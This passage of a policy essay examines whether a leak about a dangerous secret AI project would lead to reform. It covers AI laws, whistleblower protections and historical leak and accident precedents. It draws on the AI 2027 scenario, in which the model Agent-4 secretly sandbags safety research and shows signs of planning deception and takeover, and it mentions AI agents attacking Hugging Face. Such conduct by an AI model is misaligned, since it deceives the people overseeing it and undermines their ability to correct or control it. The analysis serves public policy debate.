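Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee's members cited the incident in their early advice, when they recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. They also wanted to let companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies could see the models early. The incident seems to have made an existing plan more specific and perhaps tougher.

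The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. New York passed the RAISE Act, its main law on advanced AI, before the Hugging Face attack. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI already requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. But a loss of control generally counts as one only if it kills or injures somebody, so the law may not have required a report of either OpenAI incident. A legislature writing such a rule today would have better examples of what to include.

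The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, plans hearings in the new Congress after federal auditors got four popular chatbots to help them plan terrorist attacks, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. Those tests concerned people misusing AI, and a law against that might do little about agents acting on their own.

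It is too early to call any of these responses lasting. The inquiries could end without new rules, and companies can ignore voluntary promises once attention fades. Australia's bill still has to pass parliament, where lawmakers must decide which incidents companies have to report and within how many days. Even if the law takes effect in 2027, it could not meet the ten-year test for lasting reform until 2037.

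## Would a leak from a secret AI project follow the same course?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, predicts such a leak. In the scenario, an insider gives *The New York Times* a memo in October 2027 by safety researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The researchers argue that the company's secret model, Agent-4, may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and researchers. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down in one ending and 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the other,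 in which AI systems have killed almost everyone by 2030.

The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and is presented as one of many possible futures. Much of the episode resembles earlier leaks. Allies protest, Congress demands testimony, and the president sets up a body he can influence, as Gerald Ford did in January 1975. But a committee created by contract, which includes the company's own leaders, makes the key decision, with no role for Congress or the courts.

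### What would carry over

Secrecy would work in much the same way. In AI 2027, a Pentagon contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a clearance, and the company sidelines or dismisses some AI safety sympathisers because they might talk. Britain's AI safety institute learns nothing, because the company had promised to share only models it was about to release. A real project like this could be a special access program, known to a few committee leaders with little help from staff. Those leaders would need technical advice even more than the legislators who were told about the wiretapping did.

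Congress would learn a little more under one pending bill. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a proposal to make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report any acute national-security risk within 72 hours. The defense secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees, so a few legislators might hear of a dangerous model within ten days without a leak. But someone at the company would first have to decide that the risk was acute, and the bill is mainly about theft, sabotage and spying.

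Officials would also point to a foreign enemy, as they did when they asked *The New York Times* to hold its wiretapping story. They cited terrorism as a reason to keep that program secret, and the argument lost some of its force once the story was published. Competition with a rival, however, would still be a reason to continue an AI project after the public learned of it. In the scenario, the main reason for not pausing is that a Chinese company is two months behind OpenBrain. Outsiders would find such an estimate hard to check because it would rest partly on secret intelligence.

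Investigators would probably find the leaker faster than they did in most earlier cases. In the scenario, OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers left, and the FBI could compare their database logs as it did in the Brinksman case. Copies of Agent-4 also monitor the company's network for suspicious traffic, so the model described in the memo could help identify the leaker.

### The law facing an AI leaker

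If the leaker works for a Pentagon contractor and the project is classified, prosecutors can use the Espionage Act, as they did against Reality Winner. They would have to show that the leaked memo related to the national defense. A description of a model's skill at hacking or designing biological weapons almost certainly would. A memo about a model's dishonesty is a less clear case, but the Supreme Court's broad reading of "national defense" would probably cover it if the armed forces planned to use the model. An employee of a government laboratory such as Los Alamos would face the same law. Either leaker could also lose their clearance and, under the nondisclosure agreement they signed, any earnings from a book.

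Different rules apply if the company has no government contract. Under the White House order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. A company that builds a dangerous model entirely with its own money has trade secrets. Stealing those is a federal crime, but prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to economically benefit someone other than the owner, which would be hard if a researcher leaked them to warn the public. The company could still sue the researcher for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

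The Atomic Energy Act makes information secret from the moment it is created if it concerns the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy. The act does not list AI, so a training method becomes secret only when an authorised official classifies it, and a university researcher who discovers the same method independently can publish it. If a model produced a workable design for a nuclear weapon, the act would probably still make that design secret at once, though no court seems to have considered the point.

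Congress could pass a law letting the attorney general seek injunctions against publishing AI secrets, like the one that delayed *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. Without such a law, the government would have to meet the much harder test from the Pentagon Papers case.

### What AI whistleblower laws protect

In 2024, Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal.

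California partly filled the gap with its 2025 law on advanced AI, which protects employees responsible for safety if they report a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They say states mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking, with New York as the exception. A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

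The main federal proposal in the United States is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. Workers who won a retaliation case would get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, and companies could not use employment contracts to take these rights away.

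Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in early December. A separate bill on contractor whistleblowers stalled in the House on 30 November, when a member objected that too few colleagues were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

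Grassley's bill would not protect the leaker in the scenario. It covers only a "lawful act", and the recipients it lists are regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the employee's superiors. It doesn't mention the press or classified information.

Someone inside a secret government project may already have better protection than an engineer at an ordinary AI company. Federal laws forbid reprisals against defence and intelligence contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. To be protected, they must report it to an inspector general or to certain officials or members of Congress. The procedure for bringing an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees is narrower, and an inspector general might treat a worry about misalignment as a policy disagreement. The employee also couldn't legally ask an independent AI researcher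 for a second opinion.

### A danger that people dispute

Seymour Hersh's 1974 story described things the CIA had already done, whereas an AI leaker would more likely be reporting something that might happen. The Church Committee could establish whether the CIA had opened letters, but a committee investigating Agent-4 would have to predict what the model would do once it had more power.

Disagreement of this kind has already slowed Congress. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill requiring advanced AI models to have an emergency shutdown switch. Rand Paul blocked it and proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected because it would cause more delay (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The same week, President Trump called the claim that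 AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). By the end of the month, wider Senate talks between the parties had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

A disputed risk therefore makes reform less likely, though perhaps only slightly, since illegality has been a poor predictor of reform too.

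### Evidence that only experts can read

Anyone could understand the order Snowden leaked, which required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over phone records. The evidence against Agent-4, an AI in the AI 2027 scenario, is much harder to follow. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been secretly doing that work badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often "thinks" about deception and takeover, but such probes also give false alarms. Experiments on models deliberately given misaligned goals show that training would probably not have removed such goals from Agent-4, but they don't prove that it has them.

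Officials could respond to a memo like that without denying it, by releasing a statement from a respected scientist who found it inconclusive, and the scientist might be right. This makes reform less likely.

Mordechai Vanunu's 1986 leak about Israel's nuclear weapons was also hard to verify. *The Sunday Times* spent weeks having nuclear scientists check his photographs and account. Before it published, Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison, and Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. The scientists could at least compare his photographs with known physics, whereas an AI researcher outside the project could not repeat the tests on Agent-4 without access to the model.

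Independent evaluators could help if they already worked inside the company and were allowed to report to Congress, because legislators could then ask them about a leaked memo.

### No victims yet

A leak that warns of a future disaster is also less likely to lead to reform, because there are no victims yet to complain to Congress or sue. If people sued over the risk, American courts would probably call the injury speculative, as the Supreme Court did in the 2013 challenge to Section 702.

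Voters may have other reasons to care about AI. In the scenario, many legislators who want to stop AI are worried about jobs. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. This anger could help a leak lead to a law, but the law might address electricity and employment and not misalignment.

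### Officials who share the danger

Reform is more likely than in the surveillance cases because a misaligned AI might physically endanger the president, his family, his generals and the leaders of the rival country, whereas the collection of phone records posed no physical danger to him. The shared danger could also lead enemies to reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought them close to nuclear war, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963.

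Kennedy and Khrushchev both believed that nuclear war was a real danger, but a president who considers AI takeover a hoax, or who fears China more, could read the leaked memo and order the project to speed up. In AI 2027, the White House is already frightened when the memo leaks, yet in one of the two endings the committee still votes to continue.

### A company with interests of its own

Unlike the NSA, a private AI developer has shareholders and competitors, and it would know more about the model than anyone investigating it. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra training and monitoring that would let work continue at almost full speed. Such a proposal appeals to officials who want to act without falling behind.

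Other people in the industry might push the opposite way. In the scenario, OpenBrain's trailing competitors lobby for rules to slow it down, but too late. OpenBrain's employees protest so strongly that the government drops the idea of replacing their chief executive, and they could presumably protest about safety as well. Outsiders can also put pressure on a company more easily than on a government agency. California has sued OpenAI, and European regulators can restrict what it sells, but neither could do much to the NSA.

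Moderate rules on testing and reporting are probably more likely if the developer is a private company, because companies can tolerate such rules and sometimes want their rivals to follow them. A halt is less likely, because the company would lose its lead.

### Publication that could do harm

A memo can warn the public without explaining how to build the model, but other material leaked with it could be dangerous. The newspaper story in the scenario cites tests of Agent-4's ability to help make biological weapons, and an appendix describing those tests could help a terrorist. Stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be worse, because nobody could recall the copies.

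This makes reform less likely. Editors would have better reasons to hold the story or cut the evidence readers need to judge it, and judges might be more willing to grant an injunction. If a rival learned something useful, officials could blame the leaker for narrowing the American lead, then cite the narrower lead as a reason not to pause. A leaker who wanted reform would be wise to withhold the most dangerous material, as Daniel Ellsberg did.

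### How far AI could advance before a law passed

Congress took about 46 months to pass FISA after Hersh's story and about 24 months to pass the USA FREEDOM Act after the first Snowden story. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures AI progress in a way that can be compared with those delays. It estimates the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing, counted in the hours a skilled person would need.

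Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI systems could do was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double 6 times in the 24 months between the Snowden leak and the law that followed, and 11.5 times in the 46 months FISA took. If a system could do one-hour tasks on the day of a leak, it could do 64-hour tasks when a law arrived on the Snowden schedule. On the FISA schedule, it could do tasks of about 2,900 hours, which is nearly a year and a half of full-time work for a person.

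The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives two others, based on different periods.

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 46 months | Doublings in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 15.7 | 8.2 |
| 4 months | Anthropic, 2026 | 11.5 | 6 |
| 196 days | METR, since 2019 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

These figures are only an illustration. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it is unclear whether the trend holds for tasks that take weeks or months. Models that can complete longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, and two laws are a weak basis for predicting how long a third would take. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the length of task that models can complete would grow to about 13 times its starting value in 24 months, so a law written for the leaked model would by then apply to very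 different systems.

Other responses took less time. The Senate created the Church Committee 36 days after Hersh's story, about a third of a four-month doubling period. Barack Obama announced his changes to the phone-records program after seven months, just under two doublings. In AI 2027, events move faster than either response, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-4's successor in November, a month after the leak. By then, a committee formed on the 1975 schedule would barely have met.

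### Fear can speed governments up

Governments may respond faster than they did to past leaks if officials believe the danger is immediate. Four days after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, Angela Merkel's government announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would shut down. Her coalition had extended the working lives of German reactors a few months earlier. On 30 June, less than four months after the disaster, parliament voted to close eight reactors for good and the remaining nine by 2022, even though German experts still disputed the risk.

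Acting so quickly had legal and financial consequences. German courts later found that the authorities had closed one plant unlawfully, without properly hearing its owner, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion over the phase-out. Germany had advantages that an AI leaker could not count on. It had passed an earlier phase-out law in 2002, so the policy was familiar, and closing reactors gave no military advantage to a rival. People around the world had also watched the explosions at Fukushima on television, which is far more persuasive than a memo about probes and noise.

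Congress moved even faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Patriot Act became law 45 days later, but it expanded surveillance. Frightened governments act quickly against what they fear most. If an AI leak made the US government more afraid of China than of the model, it could quickly give the project more money and tighten its secrecy.

Congress at least has some bills ready. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking it to require more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. They also describe a new House caucus on AI safety that intends to assess incidents quickly and brief other members. The incoming Democratic majorities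 have promised many subpoenas. But some incoming committee leaders, who want to protect their own powers, are lobbying against a special panel on AI, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes.

### Are accidents a better comparison?

Surveillance leaks concern what a government may do to its citizens, while a leak about a dangerous AI model would concern whether engineers can control it. Nuclear and industrial accidents are more useful precedents for that question. In such accidents, the operators are often private companies, the evidence is technical, and experts disagree about the remaining risk.

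On this view the prospects for reform look somewhat better, because a technical failure can lead to lasting change without a crime or an identifiable victim. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nobody is known to have died, but regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and a presidential commission reported within seven months. By December the power companies had set up an institute, which still exists, to inspect one another's plants.

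A state-run AI project may be more like Windscale, where a reactor that made plutonium for Britain's bombs caught fire in October 1957. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published a shortened account but withheld the full report until 1988, partly because he feared that releasing it would hurt his chances of nuclear cooperation with the United States. In 1959 Parliament required licences for nuclear reactors but exempted the government authority that ran Windscale.

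An accident also mostly settles the argument about whether a danger is real, while the leaker in AI 2027 has only a warning. The nuclear industry had a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that designed the reactor, wrote a memo about an incident at a similar plant in Ohio, where operators had switched off the emergency cooling too early. He warned that the same mistake could damage a reactor's core and asked the company to send operators new instructions. The company had still not done so when operators at Three Mile Island made that mistake 13 months later. Nobody leaked Dunn's memo, so there is no way to know whether regulators would have acted on it.
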